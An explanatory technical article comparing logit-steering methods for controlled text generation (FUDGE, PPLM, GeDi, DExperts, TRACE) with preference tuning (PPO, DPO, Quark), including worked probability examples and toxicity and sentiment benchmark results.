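# Logit-based controlled text generation as a baseline for preference-aligned generation

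## Next-token scores, preference tuning and why the two are compared

Logit-based controlled text generation, or logit steering, is a family of methods for making a language model write with a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone, politeness or excitement. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Logit steering changes these scores as the model writes, without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

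The main alternative to steering logits is to train the model's weights. Developers of chat assistants do this with preference tuning, which trains a model on judgments of which of two texts is better. A researcher who proposes a new way to train a generator to write what readers like may compare it with a logit-steering method as a baseline. The baseline takes fewer resources, so the new method should outperform it. How much this shows depends on how the two approaches are related. They are more closely related than they look, because in theory both can aim at exactly the same distribution over texts.

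### From scores to words

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For a token a with logit z(a), following the text so far s:

p(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over every token b in the vocabulary.

The software that runs the model then samples a token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define controlled generation by making every factor in that product also conditional on the desired attribute.

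Suppose the only possible next tokens after "The film was" are "fine", "long" and "thrilling", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that someone wants the text to sound more excited. Adding ln 4 (about 1.39) to the logit for "thrilling" multiplies its exponential by four. The relative weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31. "Fine" and "long" shrink in proportion, so "fine" remains twice as likely as "long". Adding ln 4 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax divides out a factor common to every token.

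The hard part is choosing the number to add to each token's score. The word "long" looks dull, but it may open a sentence about a long, unbearable wait for the killer to appear. A good adjustment has to reflect where each token is likely to lead, so FUDGE, an early method, uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text how the finished one will turn out. Most methods also have a steering strength, a number that sets how far the signal may move the base model's scores.

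### Training the weights instead

Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's original training on a smaller set of chosen examples. As described in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), it adjusts the weights to maximise the probability of each token in the examples, given the true tokens before it. A model trained on a few thousand breathless film reviews will write more breathlessly. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the update works token by token towards one specific response, so the model never learns which responses are worse.

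A reward model supplies that missing comparison. It is usually a language model fine-tuned to output a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Its training data are pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to relate scores to choices. It gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of ln 4 for response 1 gives 80%. The score is a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training hard against it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the text gets worse.

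Preference tuning therefore does not simply maximise the reward. Let p be the reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and let m be any candidate to replace it. The objective is to find the m with the highest value of

J(m) = (expected reward of m's texts) − β × KL(m ‖ p).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log m(y | x) − log p(y | x) over the texts that m generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as m gives more probability to texts that are unlikely under p. β controls how strongly m is penalised for departing from p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best possible m puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a better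 reward model would not prevent it.

The three-word example shows the effect of the penalty when each word is a complete response, "thrilling" has a reward of ln 4, the other two have a reward of zero, and β is 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives J = 0.14. Always answering "thrilling" gives the full reward of 1.39 but a KL penalty of 2.30, so J = −0.92. The distribution 0.46, 0.23, 0.31 gives J = 0.26, the maximum.

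Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that pursues this objective by trial and error. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then repeats the cycle. The "proximal" part is a clipping rule. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), this rule keeps training stable by restricting the size of each update.

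Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor the trial and error, because the objective has a solution that one can write down. Call it q:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This distribution multiplies each text's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes for completeness, rewrites the objective as J(m) = β log Z(x) − β KL(m ‖ q). The first term does not depend on m, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when m equals q.

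Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/p(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Z term is identical for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels from the difference in rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model uses. DPO replaces q with the model being trained and adjusts its weights to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that PPO and DPO then share the same objective if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They add that when preferences are nearly unanimous, DPO may overfit the recorded choices and neglect the KL penalty.

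### The same optimum, one token at a time

The formula for q is impractical to use directly for generating text because Z(x) sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. But q can be factored into next-token probabilities, the same form a language model uses to generate text one token at a time.

Let s now stand for the prompt together with whatever the model has written so far. The soft value of s is

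V(s) = β × log E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over all the endings that the reference model might write from s, each counted by its probability. To find the total probability that q gives to texts beginning with s, add up q over all those endings. The sum comes to the reference probability of s times exp(V(s)/β), divided by Z(x). Do the same for s with one more token a, divide the second result by the first, and what remains is q's probability for that token:

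q(a | s) = p(a | s) × exp(V(s + a)/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

The denominator is the same for every candidate a, so dropping it doesn't change the softmax. The rule therefore amounts to adding V(s + a)/β to the logit of each token a. Multiplying the steps over a whole text cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves exp(r/β)/Z(x), which gives the original formula. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the result as a theorem in *Q♯* and credit it to earlier work.

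So a frozen model with exact soft values added to its logits would generate every text with the same probability as an ideally preference-tuned model. This holds for any reward, including one that tracks humour or excitement, so one cannot argue from the mathematics alone that changing next-token scores is too crude for such qualities. If a fine-tuned generator does better in an experiment where both methods use the same reference model, reward and β, the difference must come from how closely each method approximated q.

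V is hard to compute exactly, however, because it contains the same sum over endings that made Z(x) intractable. Practical methods estimate V or, in some cases, a different quantity. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a scorer to predict the plain expected reward of the base model's endings. They prove that adding this expected reward to the logits is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence one token at a time. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than DPO's, which applies to whole texts.

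Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show how much the expected reward and the soft value can differ. After the first of two tokens, the reward is always 0.1. After the second, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is only 0.05. With β = 0.1, the soft value is still 0.1 for the first token but about 0.70 for the second, because a steered model would then reach the rewarded ending nearly every time. If the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, steering by expected reward picks the second 38% of the time, and exact steering picks it more than 99% of the time. At β = 1, the first token has the higher soft value, 0.1 against 0.08, because the KL penalty for steering to the rare ending outweighs its reward.

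In their experiments, the better formula reduced drift more than it improved accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the language model Llama 3 8B solved 69.1% alone, 77.8% with the plain average and 78.4% with estimated soft values. The KL divergence from the original model was 6.39 with the plain average and 2.65 with soft values. These problems have right and wrong answers, and the gap may be quite different where the reward is a matter of taste.

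Preference tuning also only approximates q, but for different reasons. Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network architecture may be unable to represent q. Training can also end too early, and DPO learns from a finite number of preference pairs. Their most useful point for interpreting comparisons is the distinction between defining the wrong target, with a reward that does not capture what people want, and approximating the right target badly. They treat fine-tuning and decoding-time methods as two ways to approximate a target. If an experiment compares steering with a sentiment classifier to fine-tuning on human choices, it changes both the target and the method, so we cannot tell from the result which change mattered.

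PPO and DPO have to compute updates through the whole large model during training, but generation then takes no more computation than before. Logit steering can train a much smaller model instead. Zhou and colleagues used a value model of one billion parameters to raise the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, logit steering adds computation at every token, because something has to score the candidates. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reduces this by scoring only the few tokens that the base model ranks highest, which is another approximation. In return for the extra computation, the user can change the steering strength or swap the attribute without retraining the generator.

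### Prompting, activation steering and best-of-N

Several other methods also leave the weights unchanged. Prompting adds a request, such as "write this as a suspenseful scene", to the text that the model reads. This changes the logits indirectly, because the model is continuing a different text. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its hidden layers compute before the logits. Liang and colleagues classify it as latent space manipulation and consider it especially suited to subtle shifts in sentiment or style.

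In best-of-N, the base model writes N complete texts in its usual way, a reward model scores them, and the reader gets the highest-scoring one. Because the reward model scores only finished texts, the method doesn't need to estimate a soft value and avoids the errors that reward models make on partial text. It also stays close to the base model, with a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 for N = 4 and 2.9 for N = 50. The drawback is that all N texts must be generated in full before one can be returned. Mudgal and colleagues tried an intermediate method that chooses among short blocks of text during generation. With response length as the reward, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50. Length is easy to reward, though, and the block method did worse than best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness.

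### Baselines and subjective quality

A baseline is a method that researchers run under the same conditions as the one they are proposing, so that they can compare the scores. If 70% of readers find a tuned model's stories exciting, researchers need the untuned model's score to tell whether training had an effect, and its score with logit steering that takes little compute to tell whether that effect required training the weights. Calling a method a baseline doesn't imply that it is worse. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, propose logit steering and include PPO, DPO and best-of-N among their baselines.

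Researchers tune their own method carefully but may run the baseline at its default setting. This matters for logit steering, which either has no effect or ruins the prose when its strength is poorly chosen. Mudgal and colleagues vary the strength of every method and plot reward against KL divergence from the base model, so that no method looks good merely because it moved further from the base model. They also observe that measuring divergence over whole texts favours PPO and DPO, which optimise the trade-off between reward and that divergence.

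How much any such score means depends on the attribute. A one-line program can check whether a story contains the word "lighthouse", and two readers who disagree about it cannot both be right. But two equally competent readers can disagree about whether a story is funny without either being mistaken. A subjective quality is one on which competent readers can reasonably differ, such as humour, excitement or fit with a person's taste. Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction between hard control, over vocabulary, length and structure, and soft control, over sentiment, style, topic and safety. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because topic falls under soft control, yet few readers would disagree about whether a paragraph is about football.

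Such disagreement is common in preference data. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% in a 2020 study of summaries and 72% in a 2022 study of instruction-following, where choosing at random between two texts would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences of taste, and an agreement rate cannot separate the two. A single Bradley–Terry reward cannot separate them either, because it gives each text one score for everybody. That score enters the target q whether the method trains the weights or adjusts the logits.

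## FUDGE: steering with a classifier that predicts how a text will end

Exact steering needs an average, for each candidate token, over all the endings that token might lead to. FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, estimates that average with a text classifier. Yang and Klein (2021) designed it to work with any language model whose next-token scores are available.

### Labelling unfinished texts

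The training data are complete texts, each labeled for the attribute. Yang and Klein take every prefix of each text, from the first token alone to the full text, and give it the label of the whole text. An 80-token review labeled "excited" becomes 80 training examples with that label. One of them is "The film", even though those two words don't express excitement.

These labels train the classifier to predict how a text will end, even though they look wrong for the prefix alone. Suppose 1,000 training texts begin "The film was long" and 300 of them become excited. The same prefix then appears with both labels, and the output that minimises the classifier's average loss is 0.3, the share of those texts that become excited. A classifier trained only on finished reviews would treat the four words as a complete review, and they read like a complaint.

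At each step, the base model scores its whole vocabulary and FUDGE keeps the 200 most likely tokens. It appends each one to the text so far and runs the classifier on the 200 results. It then multiplies each token's base probability by the classifier's output, divides the products by their sum and samples the next token. The limit of 200 saves a lot of computation, because GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in these early experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. However, tokens outside the top 200 cannot be sampled, however well they would serve the attribute.

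### Why the probabilities multiply

The product comes from Bayes' rule. Let C be the event that the finished text has the attribute, s the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. The steered model should give a the probability it has among those base-model texts for which C is true:

p(a | s, C) = p(a | s) × P(C | s + a) / P(C | s).

The base model supplies p(a | s), and the classifier estimates P(C | s + a). The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out.

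Take "The film was" again, with base probabilities of 0.6 for "fine", 0.3 for "long" and 0.1 for "thrilling". Suppose the classifier puts the chance of an excited text at 0.1 after "fine", 0.3 after "long" and 0.8 after "thrilling". The products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum, 0.23, gives 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35. "Long" is now the most likely word, even though "thrilling" has the best classifier score, because the base model was three times as likely to write "long" as "thrilling". If the classifier is right, the sum also means that 23% of the texts the unsteered model would write from this point would turn out excited.

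FUDGE is a special case of steering by soft values. Let the reward of a finished text x be r = β log P(C | x), so that exp(r/β) = P(C | x). Averaging this over the base model's endings for a partial text s gives P(C | s), so the soft value divided by β is log P(C | s). Adding this to a token's logit is the same as multiplying the token's probability by the classifier's output. With a perfect classifier, FUDGE would therefore sample from exactly the distribution that preference tuning targets under this reward.

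A real classifier falls short of that because it makes ordinary prediction errors and because it learns how its training texts continue, whereas Bayes' rule requires predicting how the base model would continue. If professional critics wrote the training reviews, the 0.3 for "The film was long" reflects how critics continue from those words. The training texts match the base model's continuations best when the base model generated those texts.

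Many versions add a steering strength by raising the classifier's output to a power. Squaring it in the example changes the probabilities to 0.06, 0.28 and 0.66, so "thrilling" is now the most likely word by a wide margin. This departs from Bayes' rule and makes the text more likely to have the desired attribute, but it also loses more of the base model's variety.

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, instead take a weighted average of the two sets of logits, with weight λ on the classifier and 1 − λ on the base model. They set λ to 0.8, which shrinks every difference between base-model logits to a fifth of its size. A token that the base model considered 32 times as likely as another is then only twice as likely, before the classifier's contribution is added. The text still stayed fluent, and they suggest this may be because they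 allowed only the 50 most likely tokens. When λ was above 0.9, the text deteriorated sharply.

Their study also shows that the method works on a much larger model than GPT-2. They steered the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct towards Japanese simple enough for beginners, using a small classifier that predicts a sentence's difficulty from its opening. Six learners talked to the chatbot. They could understand 39.4% of its replies with a prompt asking for simple language and 83.3% with FUDGE. The sample was small, and Jin and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned generator, which they considered impractical because labelled dialogue is scarce. But the learners rated their own understanding, which they can judge better than anyone else.

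### PPLM and GeDi

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduces PPLM, which also starts from Bayes' rule but applies it inside the network. The base model, GPT-2, stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token and uses them to predict the next one. For each new token, PPLM runs the base model and scores the result with a small attribute model. It then computes a gradient, the direction in which a slight change to the stored vectors would raise the score most, and moves them that way. After three to ten such updates, the base model runs again on the altered vectors and produces new logits.

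Without constraints, the updates soon lead to unnatural text that still scores well under the attribute model. PPLM therefore penalises divergence from the original next-token distribution and blends the new distribution with the old one before sampling. The blending works on next-token probabilities, but the steering happens earlier, in the hidden states, so PPLM is only loosely a logit method. An, Park and colleagues (2026) class it as activation steering in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*.

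As a weak baseline, Dathathri and colleagues also tried multiplying the base probability by the output of a sentiment classifier trained on whole sentences. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of the resulting texts, about the same as the 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2 in a separate comparison. In the topic tests, where a simple boost to listed words also trailed PPLM, they concluded that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. FUDGE casts doubt on that conclusion because it steers well with the same product. The baseline probably failed because its classifier had never learned to judge unfinished text.

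*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier with a second, smaller language model. This model is fine-tuned on labelled texts that each begin with a control code, such as "positive" or "negative". It becomes a class-conditional language model, whose next-token predictions depend on the code. During generation, GeDi runs this model twice on the same text, once under each code, and compares the predictions.

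Suppose both codes are equally likely at the start, and the guide gives "thrilling" a probability of 0.04 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text starting with "thrilling" is positive is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.03 under both codes, the result is 0.5, which favors neither code. The guide's general tendency to predict film vocabulary therefore cancels out, and only the difference between the codes affects the base model's output. For later tokens, the calculation uses the probability of the whole text so far under each code.

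With a perfect guide, this would be the same quantity that FUDGE's classifier estimates, because the probability of a prefix under a code already accounts for every possible continuation. To get firmer control, Krause and colleagues depart from that quantity by adjusting for the length of the text, raising the class probability to a power greater than one and discarding many of the tokens with low class probabilities. They also train the guide to identify the correct code of a complete text as well as to predict the next token.

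GeDi's advantage is speed. An ordinary classifier has to process every candidate separately, so FUDGE scores only 200 candidates per step, while GeDi's guide covers the whole vocabulary in two passes. Krause and colleagues timed the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) at 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi, and 3.116 with PPLM at ten updates per token. FUDGE is also much faster than PPLM. Yang and Klein report that FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours.

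| Method | What it trains | What it runs for each token | What it needs from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | A classifier, on prefixes of labelled texts | The base model once, then the classifier on up to 200 candidates | Next-token scores |
| PPLM | A one-layer classifier, or nothing if a word list defines the attribute | Three to ten gradient updates, each with a pass forwards and backwards | Weights and hidden states |
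| GeDi | A class-conditional language model (345 million parameters in the original tests) | The base model once and the guide twice | Next-token scores and a shared set of tokens |

PPLM needs the least training, with about a thousand trained parameters per attribute, but the most compute to generate text. GeDi is still used as a baseline, for example by An and colleagues, who run it on Llama 3.1 8B.

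### FUDGE against a fine-tuned generator

Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM and a fine-tuned generator on PPLM's topic task. The task has seven topics, including space, religion and politics, each with a word list, and 20 openings such as "The issue focused". Each method is represented by three texts for every combination of topic and opening, or 420 in total. For PPLM, they reused the texts its developers had published. The fine-tuned generator, FINETUNE, is GPT-2 trained further to write text containing words given in advance.

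Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read each pair of texts and marked which was on topic. FUDGE scored 0.76 and FINETUNE 0.24. The workers also gave FUDGE an average fluency rating of 4.22 out of 5 and FINETUNE 3.95.

Each topic score is the share of a system's texts that the workers judged to be on topic. The scores add up to one, but they aren't win rates, because the workers could also answer "both" or "neither". For instance, if only FUDGE's text was on topic in 60% of pairs, only FINETUNE's in 8%, both in 16% and neither in 16%, the scores would still be 0.76 and 0.24, but FUDGE would have won 60% of the comparisons and tied 32%. The gap between the scores is too large to be chance, since with 420 texts per system the standard error of each share is only about 0.02.

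The result's weakness is that FINETUNE was trained on text generated by a language model, which Yang and Klein suspect made it repetitive. FUDGE's classifier has to predict how the base model will continue a text, so the base model's own output is close to ideal training data for it. But a generator trained on that output learns to reproduce the base model's flaws, with no human prose to correct them.

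In principle, FUDGE and FINETUNE have roughly the same target. A model that learned perfectly from the base model's own texts, with the words they contain supplied in advance, would reproduce the base model's distribution over texts containing those words, and Bayes' rule gives FUDGE roughly the same distribution. The gap of 0.52 therefore largely reflects how far one finetuning run fell short of that target, plus any added effect of FUDGE's steering strength, for which FINETUNE has no equivalent. A run on human-written articles about space or religion might have come much closer to FUDGE or overtaken it.

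The experiment did not test preference tuning, because FINETUNE was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward or readers' choices. To test it, Yang and Klein would have had to train a generator with PPO or DPO towards the same attribute, ideally with FUDGE's own classifier as the reward, and match how far each system moved from the base model. Readers also mostly agree on a text's topic, but not on how exciting it is. Researchers later collected excitement ratings for FUDGE's output.

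### Other fine-tuned comparators

Krause and colleagues ran a neater test, in which a single model fine-tuned on film reviews both wrote text directly and guided GPT-2. The task was to continue book chapters in a positive tone. Raters scored positivity at 3.36 out of 5 when the model wrote and 3.65 when it guided. Genre differed more. When the model wrote, 61% of the texts resembled film reviews, and the score for resembling a book was 2.92. When it guided GPT-2, those figures were 2% and 4.19. Only the contrast between the codes reached GPT-2, so the positive tone carried over but the review style mostly did not. However, the fine-tuned model had 345 million parameters and the GPT-2 it guided had 1.5 billion, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-2's larger size.

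Logit steering looks much worse on harder attributes. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) compares FUDGE and PPLM with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and matching texts, which it calls an "oracle", meaning a benchmark for what is achievable. The tasks include writing a sentence with a prescribed grammatical structure, and the paper reports that methods such as FUDGE and PPLM fail on such complex controls. One reason it gives is that these methods write strictly from left to right, while a sentence's structure depends on words still to come. FUDGE's classifier is meant to anticipate those words, but predicting that a text will mention planets is much easier than predicting its full grammatical tree.

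Dathathri and colleagues had already tested steering against preference tuning more than a year before FUDGE. They compared PPLM with a GPT-2 that OpenAI researchers had tuned by reinforcement learning on human judgments of which texts were more positive. Raters compared 45 pairs of texts and could again answer "both" or "neither". They found 84.4% of PPLM's texts positive and 13.3% of the tuned model's, or 38 texts against six. An automatic sentiment classifier, however, counted 77.8% of the tuned model's texts as positive, almost the same as PPLM's 78.8% across positive and negative texts together.

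PPLM also benefited from generating several versions of each text and keeping the one its attribute model scored highest, whereas raters saw the tuned model's texts without any such selection. In a separate test covering both sentiments, PPLM's accuracy was 73.7% with this selection and 39.6% without it. The tuned model's texts had a perplexity of 217, against 47 for PPLM's, which suggests that training had pushed the tuned model far from ordinary prose.

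## DExperts and the toxicity test that became a standard comparison

The early tests of FUDGE, GeDi and PPLM each used different prompts, raters and questions, so their scores are hard to compare. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used one large set of prompts to compare several methods of making GPT-2 less toxic. Other researchers then added PPO, DPO and newer forms of logit steering to the comparison, reusing the prompts, the measures and often the scores.

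### Adding one model's logits and subtracting another's

DExperts, short for Decoding-time Experts, runs two extra language models next to the base model. The expert is a model fine-tuned on text with the desired attribute, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on text with the opposite attribute. All three score the next token, and the steered logits are

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. Adding to logits multiplies probabilities, so the steered probability of token a after text s is proportional to

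p(a | s) × (p⁺(a | s) / p⁻(a | s))^α.

In the "The film was" example again, the base probabilities are 0.6 for "fine", 0.3 for "long" and 0.1 for "thrilling". Suppose an expert in excited writing gives these words 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an anti-expert gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and both put the rest of their probability on other words. The ratios of expert to anti-expert probability are 0.5, 1 and 4. With α = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by these ratios gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to one and need no rescaling. With α = 2, the ratios are squared to 0.25, 1 and 16, and the final probabilities after rescaling are about 0.07, 0.15 and 0.78.

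"Long" has a ratio of 1 because both guides assign it the same probability. As in GeDi, anything the two guides have in common cancels out. Liu and colleagues trained both guides on online comments so that the difference between them would reflect toxicity rather than the general style of comments. When they used the base model in place of the expert, the text was more toxic and much less fluent.

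The ratio also steers more strongly than Bayes' rule requires. If both guides have learned their kinds of text perfectly, the ratio for a token is the factor by which that token changes the odds that the text will be of the desired kind. FUDGE multiplies by the probability that the text will be of that kind. Suppose one token leaves a 90% chance of a civil text and another leaves a 99% chance. FUDGE raises the second token's probability relative to the first by a factor of 1.1. The odds of a civil text are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, so DExperts raises it by a factor of 11 with α = 1, and 121 with α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose for toxicity.

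Because these factors can be so large, unlikely tokens need to be filtered out first. Before adding the guides' logits, Liu and colleagues apply top-p sampling to the base model's probabilities, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the base model and the anti-expert both give "wow" a probability of 0.00001 after "The film was", and the expert gives it 0.01. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 1,000, and its square is a million. Multiplying that by the base model's probability gives 10, compared with 2.05 for the other three words together. Without a filter, the steered model would write "The film was wow" 83% of the time. With p = 0.95, the filter removes "wow" before the guides' logits are added. But with p = 0.8, it would also remove "thrilling", whatever the value of α.

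The guides can be much smaller than the base model. With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base, guides of 124 million parameters reduced toxicity slightly more than guides of 774 million, but the text was somewhat less fluent. Guides trained for about three minutes on roughly 650 comments each matched GeDi. DExperts also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could use only through OpenAI's online service, which returned scores for the top 100 tokens. Researchers later used the same arithmetic to transfer the effects of training to much larger chat models.

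### The test and its first results

The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and split each into an opening, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation. They scored both with Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

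Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts with nontoxic scores, because they wanted to know how often a user would meet offensive text without asking for it. Each method writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, with top-p sampling at 0.9. The test then has four measures:

- **Average maximum toxicity** is the highest Perspective score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
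- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.
- **Perplexity** measures how unlikely the continuations are to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the base model.
- **Diversity** is the number of different tokens, pairs or triples among the 25 continuations, divided by the length of the text.

The first two measures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, so they give much higher figures than a single continuation would. Unsteered GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 52.0%. If every prompt carried the same risk, only about 3% of individual continuations would need to be toxic to produce that figure.

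DExperts reduced the toxicity probability to 12.8%, and GeDi reduced it to 21.7%. PPLM barely changed it, at 51.8%, although Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts because it required so much computation. The main fine-tuned generator was GPT-2 Large after domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), here meaning further training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, as scored by Perspective. Its toxicity probability was 36.0%. Its perplexity was 31.21, close to DExperts' 32.41, while the base model's was 25.45. DAPT was faster, taking 0.094 seconds per continuation compared with 0.334 for DExperts with its largest guides.

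This is good evidence against DAPT but weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general, because DAPT was trained only on nontoxic text. DExperts trained its guides on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and 160,000 that at least half had. When the nontoxic expert generated continuations alone, its toxicity probability was 46.4%, barely lower than the base model's. Most of the improvement therefore depended on toxic examples, which neither of the two fine-tuned generators was trained on.

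For the human evaluation, Liu and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers compare pairs of continuations from 120 prompts. For each pair, the workers chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or called the two equal. In comparisons with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, they chose DExperts as less toxic more often than the other model. DExperts led GPT-2 by ten percentage points and was rated equally fluent. This lead is much smaller than the 39-point gap in the automatic evaluation, partly because the workers saw randomly chosen continuations and most pairs contained nothing offensive.

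In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer sentiment. With neutral prompts, a classifier rated 94.5% of DExperts' continuations positive, against 77.2% for a DAPT model trained on positive web text. With negative prompts, the positive expert used alone produced more positive continuations than DExperts (43.8% against 36.4%), but its perplexity was higher (64 against 46), and they observed that it tended to turn every text towards films.

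### PPO and Quark

A generator can also learn from bad examples if it is fine-tuned with a reward that scores its own output. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested two such generators on the DExperts prompts. One was GPT-2 Large trained with PPO, using Perspective's nontoxicity score as the reward, and the other was trained with their new method, Quark.

In Quark, the model writes continuations and Perspective scores their toxicity. Quark sorts the texts into five equal groups by score and puts a marker for the group in front of each one. The model then trains on all the groups with ordinary next-token prediction, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and learns to associate each marker with a level of toxicity. Next, it writes new continuations using the marker for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeats. Users always generate text with that marker.

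PPO lowered the toxicity probability to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%, compared with 12.8% for DExperts. But PPO and Quark were trained on 85,000 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, with Perspective's toxicity scores as the reward. The expert and anti-expert models in DExperts learned from annotators' labels on online comments. The systems therefore differed in training target as well as method, and a system trained to improve its Perspective score should do better on a test that Perspective scores.

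Human raters saw much less difference. They judged Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of pairs and more toxic in 10%. Against PPO, they judged it less toxic in 12% of pairs and more toxic in another 12%. The figures were the same against DAPT, even though DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times Quark's. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline.

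On prompts for short stories, raters found Quark more fluent than DExperts in 38% of pairs and less fluent in 21%. They found it more topical in 36% and less topical in 19%. On the web sentences, the fluency gap was smaller, at 26% to 21%, and the two systems tied on topicality. Neither system had been trained on stories to reduce its toxicity, so the wider gap on stories suggests that the quality of DExperts' prose fell more than Quark's on unfamiliar kinds of text.

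### TRACE and a table of mixed origins

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) steers logits by multiplying the same two probabilities as FUDGE, but it has a new way to estimate the second, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. TRACE trains a hidden Markov model on ten million samples of the base model's writing. This much simpler language model moves between 4,096 hidden states and picks each token according to the current state. It is simple enough that TRACE can add up all its possible endings exactly. The attribute classifier must be simple too, so it gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text. Training the hidden Markov model takes about 20 hours, including the sampling, but happens only once per base model. Adapting to a new attribute then takes about ten seconds,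 and generation takes about 10% longer than with the base model alone.

TRACE's classifier gives each token a fixed weight, so it cannot recognise an insult made of harmless words. Its prediction loss on toxicity was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. TRACE still did very well in the test. The table below gives the main results for GPT-2 Large and who produced them.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct token pairs | Who ran it |
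| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPT (fine-tuned) | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 | Liu and colleagues |
| DExperts (logit steering) | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 | Liu and colleagues |
| PPO (fine-tuned) | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 | Lu and colleagues |
| Quark (fine-tuned) | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 | Lu and colleagues |
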